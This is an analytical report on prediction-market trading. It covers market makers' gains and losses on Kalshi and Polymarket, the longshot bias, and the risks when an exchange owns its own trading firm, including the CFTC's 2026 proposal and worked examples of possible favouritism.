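During a game, both the share of informed traders and the value of their information can jump in a second. Suppose the maker is offering 500 Yes contracts at 54 cents when Dallas scores and its true chance of winning rises from 52% to 65%. Someone in the stadium or with a faster data feed buys all 500 before the maker can cancel the offer. The maker is down 11 cents a contract, or $55 in total. At a profit of 2 cents a contract from ordinary customers, it would have to sell 2,750 more contracts to recover the loss.

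Widening the spread does little to protect a market maker just after a score, because almost every order then comes from someone who has seen it. If nine in ten orders do, the maker has to set its quotes almost 12 cents from the middle to cover its losses from a 13-cent jump, so it may as well withdraw them. It makes more sense to cancel every quote whenever something might have happened, then quote again at the new price. This requires speed, so a maker who posts an offer from a phone, as Ben did, is far more exposed than a firm whose software tracks the game. The taker who accepts Ben's outdated offer may well be a professional.

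The clearest documented case of makers losing to live information is a contract Kalshi listed in January 2026 on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in its earnings interview. A few minutes in, one of Netflix's chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes went to about 90 cents. But the rules required the exact phrase. Traders who had read the rules noticed this and bought 210,000 No contracts over the next 40 minutes, compared with 71,000 Yes contracts bought, and the price of Yes fell below 40 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara put the makers' losses during the interview at $85,407.

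Sports markets also showed signs of informed trading. Prices moved more in response to orders on the side that turned out to be right than to orders on the wrong side. Orders moved prices less than in contracts about a single company or person, perhaps because a coach may know who is injured but cannot decide the result alone.

Makers can sometimes anticipate losses from how one-sided recent trading has been. In the company and individual contracts, Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. Makers earned an average of $36 to $46 a block in most conditions but lost $12 a block after the most one-sided fifth of trading. A firm that tracks this measure can trade less when it expects to lose money. Bartlett and O'Hara didn't run this test on sports contracts.

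Slower customers may be worse off when market makers pull back. Dalen (2026) argues in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* that professional market makers can narrow the average spread and still leave slow takers with worse results when news breaks. The idea is plausible, but the only data supporting it are simulated.

### Overpriced longshots

If spreads are too thin to cover losses to informed traders, makers must be getting money elsewhere. Much of it seems to come from takers who overpay for unlikely outcomes. Economists noticed long ago that racetrack bettors overpay for outsiders and underpay for favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias.

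Suppose a contract trades at 5 cents but wins only 3% of the time. A taker who buys it loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the stake. The maker who sold it has in effect bought No at 95 cents, and earns 2 cents on average, a return of 2.1%. The maker can profit without knowing anything about the particular game, as long as it sells many such contracts and has enough capital to cover its losses on the ones that win.

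Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, tested for this bias on Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They compared each contract's outcome with its last price before closing and with earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, going back up to ten days. They excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of volume and markets open for less than a day, which left 313,972 prices on 46,282 contracts.

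Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Takers had an average return of −31.5% after fees, compared with −9.6% for makers. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Part of the difference between takers and makers comes from what they bought, since makers bought 43.5% of the cheapest contracts and 56.5% of the most expensive.

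Makers' average return was negative, even though every cent a taker loses before fees goes to a maker, because Bürgi and colleagues gave every contract equal weight, however much it cost. In the 5-cent example, one side loses 40% and the other gains 2.1%, so the average return is −19%, although 2 cents only changed hands. The averages of −9.6% for makers and −31.5% for takers therefore don't show that makers as a group lost money or that takers lost nearly a third of everything they staked.

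Bürgi and colleagues attribute the gap between makers and takers to how traders choose between the two roles. A trader who is very sure of an outcome will pay the asking price at once instead of posting a bid that may never be filled, so takers tend to have more extreme opinions. Their model, in which no one has inside information or special treatment, reproduces the pattern in the data if traders also slightly overestimate small chances.

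Takers on Kalshi also tend to overpay for Yes contracts, at both long and short odds. Becker named this the "Optimism Tax" in *Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, a trade-level study of the exchange. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Becker found that Yes contracts did worse than the matching No contracts across the price range, and that the effects were strongest in sports and entertainment.

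Bartlett and O'Hara then asked whether this overpayment is enough to cover makers' losses to informed traders. They used 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026, in two kinds of contract: those on a single company or person, and those on broad measures such as share indices and inflation. They ignored fees and assumed that makers held every position to settlement. Makers earned 1.91 cents a contract in the single company or person markets and 0.82 cents in the broad ones.

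Makers therefore did best where informed trading was heaviest. In the company and individual markets, they won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining 16 cents when they won and losing 23 when they lost. Money flowed much as it does in the Glosten–Milgrom model, except that the makers kept some of it. When the answer was No, makers gained $18.2 million from takers who had bought Yes and paid $12 million, about two-thirds of it, to takers who had bought No.

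If Yes is overpriced, a trader could sell it in every market and never buy it. In the company and individual markets, this would have earned $9.9 million, compared with $4.6 million for makers who traded on both sides. But the profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth of markets for this strategy all settled at Yes. Buying some Yes contracts insures against those cases. A firm can therefore profit by betting against its customers on balance while still quoting both sides, which makes market making harder to distinguish from directional trading.

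The evidence is mixed on whether the overpricing is fading. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker longshot bias in early 2025 than in 2024, but Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers in company and individual markets picked the losing side more and more often from late 2024 to early 2026. Even so, makers' profit stayed between about 1 and 3 cents a contract, because their average loss on losing trades grew relative to their average gain on winning ones.

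### Sports and parlays

Most of these numbers come from outside sports. Kalshi began taking sports trades in volume only in January 2025, three months before Bürgi and colleagues' data end, and they report that leaving out the category that includes sports does not change their results. Bartlett and O'Hara exclude sports from their cents-per-contract profits, but they compare prices with outcomes in every category except parlays.

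| Type of contract | How far Yes prices exceeded the rate at which Yes won |
|---|---|
| Single company or person | 4.5 percentage points |
| Entertainment | 3.1 |
| Other | 2.4 |
| Sports | 1.3 |
| Politics | 1.1 |
| Weather | 1.0 |
| Indices, inflation and other broad measures | 0.2 |

A gap of 1.3 points means that a sports contract costing 50 cents might be worth about 48.7. Buyers of Yes would then overpay slightly and buyers of No would underpay, so makers profit from the gap only as far as takers favour Yes. The comparison also uses prices from only the first 80% of each market's trading life. If a contract opens a week before a game, that leaves out the last day and a half, including all live trading.

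Le's data include the final hours before the close, when sports prices were close to accurate, but earlier prices were much less accurate. Ignoring any general tilt towards Yes or No, Le's estimates imply that a 20-cent sports contract won about 15% of the time if it traded between a week and a month before the close, and only about 8% of the time if it traded earlier. Prices were no more accurate in large sports trades than in small ones. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95, and Bürgi and colleagues found the heaviest losses on the cheapest contracts, so a sports market that looks well priced in Le's results may still overprice a 2-cent longshot.

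That gap matters most for parlays, which are nearly all longshots. Bartlett and O'Hara exclude parlays because they are combinations of other contracts, although they made up 87% of Kalshi's markets. Small markups compound when legs are combined. Suppose each of six unrelated legs has a 50% chance and the maker prices each at 52 cents. Someone who buys one leg loses 3.8% of the stake on average. The six-leg parlay is worth 1.56 cents and costs 1.98, so its buyer loses 21% on average. Competition among the firms that answer the request could keep the real markup well below this, but none of these studies measures it. There is therefore the least evidence on buyers' losses for parlays, which made up most of Kalshi's face-value volume on the weekend of the Dallas game.

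### Large and small traders

Kalshi's public trade records don't identify traders, but Polymarket's show which wallet made each trade, so researchers can add up gains and losses by account. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, does this for 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders and waited, as makers do, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer.

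About 40% of users were in profit and the top 0.1% of traders took about half of all gains, according to an interview with three of the study's co-authors in Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026). The Wall Street Journal examined more than a million Polymarket accounts and found that 0.1% of users received 67% of the profits, with fewer than 2,000 accounts making almost $500 million since November 2022, the Roosevelt Institute reports. A Bloomberg analysis found that 100,000 Polymarket wallets had lost at least $1,000, according to Finance Magnates.

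The investment bank Citizens JMP found a median return of +2.6% among traders with more than $500,000 of volume and −8% among retail users. Someone who keeps losing 8% will usually run out of money or patience long before trading $500,000, so the high-volume group consists largely of people who were already doing well. The gap therefore doesn't show that trading more makes people better at it. Akey and colleagues found a modest tendency for good months to follow good months, but caution that this too may reflect which traders stay in the sample.

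Prediction markets resemble ordinary betting in these respects. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis, based on Akey and colleagues' research, in which Polymarket users lost money at roughly the same rate as online gamblers in Britain. A few skilled accounts can take most of the winnings even on an exchange that has no trading firm of its own. Open exchanges attract such accounts because, unlike many bookmakers, they do not limit how much winners can bet.

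### Whose gains these are

The data in these studies do not show whether the makers' gains went to the operator. Kalshi's public records show the price, the size and which side was the taker, but no account names, so a trade by Kalshi's affiliate looks the same as one by Susquehanna or by Ben. Kalshi said in 2025 that big institutional market makers accounted for only about 5% of matched bids, and that the rest came from more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals. In *‘I Don’t Think The Public Has A Clue’*, Edelstein (2026) interviewed a partner in one market-making operation, SharpX Analytics, who goes by SigmaSquirrel.

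The average profit for all makers is a poor guide to what any one of them earns. Suppose makers earn 1 cent a contract overall and the affiliate does 6% of the market making, which is about the upper limit Kalshi has given for sports. The public data would look the same whether the affiliate earned 5 cents a contract and the others earned 0.74, or the affiliate lost 5 cents and the others earned 1.38. An affiliate that quotes mainly in thin markets might earn much more than average because it has little competition there, or much less because it has few ordinary customers to offset its losses to informed ones.

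The figures for makers are also only approximate profits. If a maker sells Yes at 60 cents and the answer is No, Bartlett and O'Hara credit it with 60 cents, even if it bought the contract back at 40 and made only 20. They argue that such errors largely even out over millions of trades, but the errors may not even out for a single firm. Public records also leave out fee discounts, offsetting bets on other exchanges, and the cost of staff and data.

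Even Polymarket's records don't name the owners of wallets, so an outsider could not identify a firm owned by the operator unless somebody had linked it to its wallets. Dubach also found that the direction of trade inferred from Polymarket's live data feed matched the blockchain only about 59% of the time in heavily traded markets. A study that relied on the feed would often confuse the buyer with the seller.

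Dalen's 2026 paper makes the related point that public data in general can show how much takers pay to trade, but not how much of that goes to better-informed traders and how much rewards makers for carrying risk. Separating the two requires account identifiers or internal tags. On Kalshi, the same information would be needed to work out what the affiliate earns from other users.

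## Exchanges that have their own trading firms

Nobody outside Kalshi can identify its affiliate's trades in the public records, but Kalshi has described the firm in its rulebook, in filings with the CFTC and in replies to critics. Information about other exchanges is less complete, and it is unconfirmed whether an affiliate trades on several of them.

### Kalshi Trading

Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, has traded on the exchange almost since it opened. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Affiliate Entity Member* (2021), the firm started on 28 June 2021, and one holding company owns both it and the exchange. The founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, were directors of all three companies and officers of the exchange. Kalshi described the firm as "a profit-making enterprise to help support liquidity" that made its money chiefly by earning the spread. It traded as both maker and taker,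 and often accounted for a substantial part of the exchange's quotes and volume.

The notice followed an objection from CFTC staff, who told Kalshi that it had to amend its rules before an affiliate could trade. Kalshi ordered the firm to stop trading. According to Kalshi's letter to the CFTC, spreads then kept widening and volume in the busiest contracts fell. The exchange's officers decided that this was an emergency, and on 21 September 2021 they used the emergency rule procedure to amend the rulebook and let the firm resume trading.

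This suggests that Kalshi depended heavily on its affiliate at the time. Davis-Diver dates Kalshi's first partnership with an outside market maker, Susquehanna, to April 2024. But Kalshi's letter gives no figures for the spreads or the volume, and Kalshi had an interest in showing the CFTC that it needed the affiliate. The episode is also weak evidence about the exchange today, since several large firms now quote prices there.

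The amended Rule 2.12 limits what the affiliate can do, and a nearly identical version was still in Kalshi's rulebook in early 2025. The affiliate must join as a member and follow the same rules as everyone else. It must keep its own servers, databases, software and premises, and it can't have access to the exchange's operations or to non-public information about orders, trading, settlement, contracts or compliance. Its capital can't come from the exchange company, which protects the exchange's funds from trading losses, but it does come from the holding company that owns the exchange.

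The ban on sharing information has an exception that lets the exchange inform directors it shares with the affiliate or the holding company. In 2021 these were the two people who founded and ran the exchange. A separate rule bars directors and employees from trading on non-public information or using it for anything but their official duties, so a shared director who knows what other traders are doing may not act on it for the affiliate.

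Rule 2.12 doesn't require the affiliate, Kalshi Trading, to trade any contract at any time, and Kalshi warns other members not to count on it to do so. The affiliate may place orders on "either (or both) sides of a market", and its stated business purpose is to make a profit. A designated market maker, by contrast, has to quote both sides within a set spread and for a minimum number of contracts. Unless Kalshi Trading has also signed a market maker agreement, the rule doesn't stop it from betting on only one team, but the CFTC's 2026 proposal would.

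Kalshi now tells ordinary users less about Kalshi Trading than it used to. An older version of its help page on who users trade with called Kalshi Trading "another significant player on the exchange". *Who are you trading with?*, in Kalshi's newer help center, has the same text without that passage. Users who relied on its assurance that they trade against another member, "not the exchange itself", would not learn that one of those members is the exchange's sister company.

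### The figures from late 2025

Lopes Lara first gave figures for Kalshi's trading firm after a class action accused Kalshi of hiding it from customers. She said the firm accounted for at most 6% of sports market making. Kalshi's sports volume was about $5.17 billion in November 2025, so O'Boyle estimated that the firm's share was at most about $310 million at face value.

Her percentage covers only the trades in which Kalshi Trading was the maker. Kalshi says in its filings that the firm also accepts other traders' offers. If the firm had been the taker in another 2% of sports volume, it would have been on one side of up to 8% of the trading, or about $414 million. A user who posts a limit order and waits, as Ben did, could trade against the affiliate this way.

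She also did not give a share for markets outside sports, which are usually thinner and came to about $650 million in November. As an illustration, if the affiliate had been the market maker for 30% of that volume, it would have added $195 million, and its share of all market making on Kalshi would have been nearly 9%, compared with 6% in sports.

Lopes Lara's statement that the firm was "not profitable" is even harder to interpret, because she attached no amount or period to it. Some indirect evidence suggests that the firm lost money on its trades in the early years. A study cited by Davis-Diver found that takers on Kalshi lost 1.12% per trade on average and makers gained as much, but that in the exchange's early days takers gained and makers lost. Davis-Diver connects this with the absence of institutional market makers at the time. But Kalshi Trading was already supplying a substantial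 part of the quotes, so it may well have been one of the makers that lost money. This is only a guess, since the average covers all makers and the firm was sometimes a taker.

The 6% figure also covers only one month, and Kalshi's total volume has since grown about 17-fold, from $5.82 billion in November 2025 to $98.15 billion in October 2026. If sports and combos were 85% of the October total and the affiliate still accounted for 6% of that portion, it would have traded about $5 billion that month. Its share may have fallen as larger firms arrived, or risen if it quotes many parlays, but the 6% figure doesn't show which.

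### Other exchanges

In its July 2026 proposal, the CFTC said it was aware of "approximately eight" market makers affiliated with exchanges, as O'Boyle (2026) reported in *CFTC Rule Proposal*. Elsewhere in the proposal, the CFTC said that "at least six" exchanges let an affiliate trade for its own account.

The two counts are consistent, because "at least six" is a minimum. They may also measure slightly different things. Kalshi's rulebook expressly allows an exchange to have more than one affiliate, so eight trading firms could belong to six exchanges. Both counts cover derivatives exchanges in general, though the CFTC said the practice was most common in prediction markets. Kalshi and Rothera are at most two of the six, so at least four other exchanges permit the practice. One exchange, which the CFTC did not name, already fills its affiliate's orders after everyone else's at the same price.

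| Exchange or venture | Linked company | What the linked company does there |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Kalshi Trading, under the same holding company | Trades for itself |
| Rothera | Susquehanna, which owns 45% | Trades for itself |
| Rothera | Robinhood, co-owner | Brings in customers |
| DraftKings' exchange | DraftKings, which also owns a broker | Trades for itself on three exchanges; unconfirmed whether this is one |
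| CME | FanDuel Predicts, a broker in which CME has a majority | Brings in customers |
| CME | Flutter, FanDuel's parent | Trades for itself on several platforms; unconfirmed here |
| Polymarket | In-house trading desk | Reported, but unconfirmed |
| ForecastEx | Interactive Brokers, its parent | Brings in customers; own trading unconfirmed |
| Crypto.com's exchange | Crypto.com | Own trading unconfirmed |
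| Fanatics' prediction market | Fanatics | Own trading unconfirmed |

Susquehanna can earn both a trading profit and a share of the exchange's fee from a single trade on Rothera. Suppose Rothera charged Kalshi's taker fee and Susquehanna sold Ann her 100 contracts there at 52 cents each, when the true chance of a payout was 50%. Before maker fees and costs, Susquehanna would expect to earn $2 on the trade and 79 cents as its share of the fee. It would expect only the $2 from the same sale on Kalshi, so it has a reason to prefer customers to trade on Rothera.

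Susquehanna may not count as an affiliate under the CFTC's proposal, which covers firms under common control with an exchange. Its 45% stake is less than a majority, but a large minority owner can have considerable control, depending on its agreement with the other owners. Whether Susquehanna counts as an affiliate doesn't change who gains from Ann's trade.

Sportsbook companies have the skills to make markets because they already price bets. Flutter expected to take in $50 million from market making in 2026. Its finance chief, Rob Coldrake, said he thought most of the money in prediction markets would eventually be in market making. He said Flutter's experience with parlays gave it a pricing advantage.

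Davis-Diver writes that sportsbook companies make markets on their own new platforms and on other companies'. This is plausible, but the company statements she quotes don't establish it. DraftKings did not name its three exchanges in that passage, and Flutter spoke of making markets "across prediction market platforms". If Flutter quotes prices on the contracts that FanDuel Predicts sells, it takes the other side of bets by customers its own brand brought in.

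In states where its sportsbook is legal, DraftKings aims its prediction market at professional bettors and institutions, and estimates that they make up 80% to 90% of the volume. An in-house trading firm would have fewer inexperienced customers to profit from in those states, and would lose more often to people who know as much as it does.

CME's confirmed link is with a broker, an affiliate that brings in customers. CME told the CFTC that the "most acute" risks arise when an exchange is affiliated with a proprietary trading firm, which trades with its own money. That position suits CME's interests, but the CFTC reached the same conclusion. Kalshi also has a broker, Kinetic, which it uses for perpetual futures (futures with no expiry date) but not for its sports contracts.

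### Outside market makers

Large trading firms have been slower to enter than the volume might suggest. In June, *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that Jump Trading and Susquehanna were active but that most large firms were holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns. Two months later, Davis-Diver described a busier field and reported that Jump had doubled its prediction market team in July. Exchanges mostly don't disclose their market makers, so it is hard to say how many large firms have joined. Small firms also take part. For example, SharpX Analytics, which InGame profiled in March, quotes parlays on Kalshi and a smaller platform, ProphetX.

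When Susquehanna came to Kalshi, it had been trading on European betting exchanges since 2017 through a sports betting operation in Dublin. Its prediction market team works partly from the same office. Davis-Diver argues that firms like this are better seen as "arms of Kalshi" than as independent companies, because they have contracts with Kalshi and receive benefits from it. That seems too strong for Susquehanna, which keeps its own trading gains, bears its losses and owns nearly half of a competing exchange.

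Paying market makers in shares makes it harder to distinguish an exchange's own trading firm from an outside one. InGame relayed a Bloomberg report that Jump was set to take stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket in return for making markets on them. If Jump owned 1% of Kalshi, its share of Ann's $1.75 fee would be less than 2 cents, far less than its expected trading gain of $2. Jump would also benefit if its quotes attracted enough trading to raise Kalshi's value, so it would have a reason to help the exchange grow, but it would not have a parent company's control over it.

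### What outside firms receive

Kalshi lists fee discounts and other payments, different position limits and "enhanced access" among the benefits of its main market maker program. In 2025, a participant had to quote prices for 98% of every hour on the contracts it covered. For individual basketball, hockey and baseball games, this requirement applied from 8 a.m. Eastern time until the game started. The firm could then withdraw its quotes, just as the risk of trading on outdated information increased. Under Rule 2.12, Kalshi Trading could withdraw its quotes at any time.

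The larger position allowance may be worth as much as the fee discounts. Exchanges set accountability levels, which are position sizes above which they may ask a trader to explain or reduce the position. Kalshi's early-2025 rulebook sets these levels ten times higher for market makers on the contracts they must quote, and exempts them from its ordinary position limits on contracts where they must quote both sides. A market maker needs some extra room to take the other side when nearly everyone wants to bet on Dallas, but the allowance also lets it hold a much bigger bet against Dallas than an ordinary member could.

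Kalshi pays for standing orders under a second program, the *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which is open to most ordinary US members but not to Kalshi's affiliates and employees. The program offers between $1 and $1,000 per market per day. Kalshi checks the order book once a second and scores each qualifying order by size, with less credit for prices further from the best ones. A check counts only if both sides of the book have enough contracts to meet a target.

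Suppose the Dallas contract has a daily reward of $100 and a target of 600 contracts a side, and the book stays all day as it was just before Ann arrived. Ben's 100 No contracts and Dev's 500, all at 48 cents, meet the target exactly, so Ben supplies a sixth of that side. The two sides count equally, so he gets a twelfth of the reward, or $8.33. That is more than four times the $2 he could expect from selling to Ann, and he would receive it even if nobody accepted his offer.

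This program is open to hobbyists but excludes Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading. The exclusion costs the group little, since a payment to Kalshi Trading would only move money from one sister company to another. It helps outsiders because the affiliate's orders can't claim part of a fixed reward. Customers who reach Kalshi through a broker can't take part either, so a Robinhood user who posts the same offer as Ben earns no reward.

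Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, members with a market maker agreement bid the smallest payment they would accept to meet set quoting requirements for some thinly traded contracts. In June 2026 the program covered nine groups of contracts, on subjects such as the weather, oil and what Donald Trump would say. None of the groups covered sports, and six had only one paid provider. This fits the idea that outside firms will quote major sports without such auctions, and that exchanges most need a paid or in-house firm for other contracts.

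Kalshi has a separate scheme for sports, which gives market makers in "props" (contracts on details such as a player's statistics) a share of the fees from parlays that include those props. This makes sense because a firm pricing a six-leg parlay can use the order book for each leg as a guide, so the traders who keep those books filled help to sell the parlay even if they never quote on it.

Polymarket's Maker Rebates Program pays makers only for orders that other traders accept. The program began with 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts. It avoids paying for offers that nobody wants, but it gives firms less reason to keep quoting in a quiet market.

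Market makers also earn a lot from the parlays themselves. Sportico estimated that retail users lost $117 million to market makers on Kalshi combos between January and April 2026, Davis-Diver reports. Shortly afterwards, Kalshi's data partner Dune took down the data used for such estimates, then put it behind a $40,000 paywall. The $117 million is a total, so it doesn't show how much of each dollar a parlay buyer should expect to lose. It also doesn't separate any winnings by Kalshi Trading from those of outside firms.

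Firms that answer requests for quotes can learn about the customer as well as the bet. Under the early-2025 rulebook, each request carried a code that concealed the member's name but stayed the same across requests. A firm that kept records could identify a skilled bettor's code and quote that person worse prices. This gives some support to Matt Kalish's allegation about user IDs, although the codes are pseudonyms and the rule predates Kalshi's parlay boom.

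The same rule gave the market maker 30 seconds after the customer accepted a quote to confirm it or let it lapse. If news about the quarterback broke in that time, the firm could decline the trade, whereas anyone could accept Ben's standing offer until he cancelled it. Any member, including Kalshi Trading, could answer requests on these terms.

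## How an operator could favour its own trading firm

Kalshi sees every order and quote on its exchange. It also writes the trading rules, settles the contracts and disciplines its members, and its parent company owns one of those members. When the CFTC proposed new rules in July 2026, it was concerned that an exchange in this position could give its affiliate better trading terms, pass it non-public information or treat its misconduct leniently. An exchange can also change the value of its affiliate's contracts by how it words and settles them.

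No sports prediction exchange is known to have done any of this for its affiliate, but outsiders would find most of it hard to detect.

### Information about orders and customers

Suppose the best offer on Dallas is 2,000 Yes contracts at 52 cents, and other traders offer 3,000 more at 53 to 55 cents. Frank, a large bettor, sends an order to buy 10,000 at up to 55 cents. Normally he would buy all 5,000 at the offered prices, and his order for the other 5,000 would wait in the order book at 55 cents.

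An affiliate that sees Frank's order first can front-run it by buying the 2,000 contracts at 52 cents and reselling them to him at 55. The affiliate makes 2,000 × $0.03 = $60, and Frank pays $60 more than he would have otherwise. The affiliate takes almost no risk because it knows what Frank will pay before it buys.

Even if an outsider saw the order, it would keep only about $16 of the $60, because at Kalshi's standard rates it would pay a taker fee of about $35 to buy and a maker fee of about $9 to sell. The affiliate would pay those fees to its sister company, so the group would keep nearly all of the $60.

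An exchange's computers normally match an order as soon as it arrives, so somebody would have to delay Frank's order or send the affiliate an early copy. This would leave a pattern of the affiliate buying just before large orders and selling straight afterwards. Frank might notice that cheap offers tend to vanish when he sends a big order, but traders also cancel offers for innocent reasons. Kalshi's public records would show the two trades without names, so only the exchange, or the CFTC if it demanded the records, could tell that the affiliate was the buyer. On Polymarket's international platform, an outsider could at least find a wallet that repeatedly traded this way.

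Knowing who placed the waiting orders is valuable too. The public can see that traders are offering 600 No contracts at 48 cents, but only the exchange knows that 500 of them are Dev's and whether Dev usually wins. If he does, an affiliate with that information could copy him.

The exchange also knows which users usually lose. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes preliminary findings by the New York City Council of "highly disproportionate net losses" among young users, and among individual accounts compared with institutional ones. Such comparisons most likely come from the exchanges' own account records.

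An affiliate with those records could charge some customers more. The three-team parlay described earlier was worth about 14 cents. Suppose the affiliate usually asks 15 cents but knows that Grace, a regular customer, accepts almost any price. It could charge her 17 cents and earn an extra $20 on 1,000 contracts. Doing this would be difficult in the order book, where everyone sees the same offers, but a market maker answers each request for a quote separately.

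Competition limits the practice, since Grace sees only the best quote and the affiliate loses the trade if another firm asks 16 cents. But the exchange sees all the quotes. If it told the affiliate that the best outside quote was 17 cents, the affiliate could ask 16 instead of its usual 15 and still win. Grace would pay $10 more than if the affiliate had not known the outside quote, and she could not find out, because she never sees the losing quotes.

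Where several firms compete, customers who are known to lose may get better prices, at the expense of the other market makers. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, makers had to ask 55 cents for a contract worth 50 because one buyer in ten already knew the result. An affiliate that could recognize the other nine could sell to them at 54 cents and earn 4 cents from each. The outside makers would be left with the informed buyer, on whom they lose 45 cents. They would have to raise their prices or leave, and then the affiliate could raise its own. The CFTC similarly expects that outside firms may refuse to quote on an exchange where they think an affiliate has an advantage.

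Two customers could test for different treatment by requesting the same parlay at the same moment. Different quotes would not prove that the affiliate had used the exchange's files, though, because under Kalshi's early-2025 rules, requests carried codes that let any firm recognize repeat customers. An investigator would need to show that the affiliate knew something about a customer that it could not have learned from that customer's earlier requests.

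### Trading terms

The exchange controls the connections and data feeds that affect how quickly market makers can cancel outdated offers. It also sets several other terms that are worth money.

| Term | How the exchange could help its affiliate | What that might be worth | Where the trace would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and data feeds | Deliver its data or process its cancellations sooner | $55, if it withdraws 500 offers at 54 cents before a Dallas score lifts their value to 65 | Message logs at the exchange |
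| Matching priority | Fill its orders ahead of earlier ones at the same price | $2 on average, if it gets Ann's order instead of Ben | Order records, and sometimes Ben's own records |
| Fees and rebates | Give it a private rebate | $2,500 for a quarter of a cent on a million contracts | Invoices and program agreements |
| Position limits | Let it keep selling after others reach their limits | $100, if it can then sell 5,000 contracts at 54 cents instead of 52 | Position records at the exchange and clearinghouse |
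| Trading halts | Warn it that a halt is coming | $70, if it sells 1,000 contracts at 52 cents that reopen at 45 | The halt is public, the warning is not |

Ben can check whether anyone has jumped ahead of him in the queue. Suppose 600 contracts are already waiting at the same price when he posts his offer. Cancellations by earlier traders only move him forward, so if more than 600 contracts then trade from the book at that price and none of them are his, somebody has gone ahead of him. He has to exclude trades that came from requests for quotes, and he can't identify the firm that jumped the queue. But automated traders can run this check thousands of times a day, so an exchange that regularly gave its affiliate priority would risk being caught.

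A speed advantage is harder to measure. An early 2025 version of Kalshi's Developer Agreement prohibits members from using its data connection for benchmarking or to monitor the performance of its services. An exchange has ordinary commercial reasons for such a clause, but the clause discourages tests that might reveal unequal treatment. Even a trader who measured his own delays precisely could not compare them with the affiliate's, because he could not see those.

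The affiliate's group has an advantage even if everyone pays the same fee rate. With a 1-cent spread on the Dallas contract, an outside maker paying standard fees keeps an eighth of a cent for each completed pair. The affiliate's group keeps the whole cent because the fees stay within the group. The affiliate can therefore keep quoting at prices that would drive an outsider away. This may benefit users by giving them a narrower spread, and it breaks no rule requiring equal fees.

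The *Josephson v Kalshi complaint* (2025) points to the benefits that market makers receive and notes that Kalshi owns a market maker, Kalshi Trading. Outside firms can get these benefits too, so the benefits would be evidence of favouritism only if Kalshi Trading got better terms than those firms or did less to earn them.

Outages create a similar problem to halts. Kalshi warned in a 2024 filing that members might be unable to cancel orders while its system was down, and that a catastrophic failure could erase orders and their places in the queue. It accepted no liability for either. An affiliate that could still reach the system, or that knew when trading would resume, could withdraw its outdated offers while other makers waited. Members would need the exchange's logs to find out whether one firm had access before the others.

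### Listing, wording and settlement

The exchange decides which contracts exist and when trading opens. If it tells its affiliate on Monday that on Thursday it will list a contract on a quarterback's passing yards, the affiliate has three days to build a pricing model and can be first in the queue to buy and to sell. Other traders would see only that somebody always had a price ready. The evidence would be in messages between the two companies, or in a model that the affiliate had started before the public announcement.

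An exchange could also list more of the contracts on which market makers earn most, such as longshot parlays. Its motive would be hard to establish, because popular contracts bring in fees whoever makes the market.

Wording matters most when an event almost fits the rules. During the Pinstripe Bowl, a college football game in December 2025, Kalshi offered a contract on whether the announcer would say "turf". Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) reports that he described a tackle as "turfs him", and that the market's odds on Yes surged from 25%. Someone who already knew that the exchange would count "turfs" could have made $750 by buying 1,000 contracts at 25 cents, while someone who knew it would not could have sold Yes at the higher price.

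The result of a game usually leaves less to interpret, but exchanges still make mistakes. On 5 September 2026, Western Michigan was leading Michigan 12–7 when a last pass fell incomplete and time seemed to have run out. The replay official put one second back on the clock, and Michigan won 13–12 on the next play, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Kalshi had already paid out on its $18.6 million market for the game. It then took the money back and reallocated it, according to InGame.

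If an affiliate had held 10,000 Western Michigan contracts and the first payout had treated Western Michigan as the winner, the affiliate would have received $10,000 and then lost it all in the correction. Its sister exchange would therefore have had an incentive to let the mistake stand, and might have justified doing so by citing the dispute over the extra second. The Big Ten, Michigan's conference, defended the extra second, but Associated Press' *NCAA admits replay errors, reiterates it cannot change result of Western Michigan-Michigan game* (2026) reports that the NCAA, which governs college sports, agreed it was an error. Kalshi's correction followed the official result, and there is no evidence that Kalshi Trading gained from either payout.

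A mistake can also cost the exchange its own money. In December 2025, Kalshi settled contracts on how many games National Football League teams would win, with almost two weeks left in the regular season. InGame, relying on users' posts, reported that buyers at first got back only what they had paid. Kalshi later decided to pay the full dollar to everyone who had correctly held Yes, according to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*. A user who had bought 100 contracts at 52 cents would receive $48 more than the refund. Kalshi had a financial reason to stop at the refund, but after complaints it chose the more expensive remedy. The total cost to Kalshi is unknown.

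An exchange has more discretion when its rules give no clear answer. Kalshi had a contract on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the halftime show of the February 2026 Super Bowl. She danced, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi settled the contract at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its own contract as Yes, which traders disputed. One of Kalshi's Yes holders complained to the CFTC and asked for $3,700. The law firm Steptoe writes that Kalshi relied on a clause giving it discretion in unresolved cases, and that the CFTC distanced itself from the dispute because exchanges have their own rulebooks.

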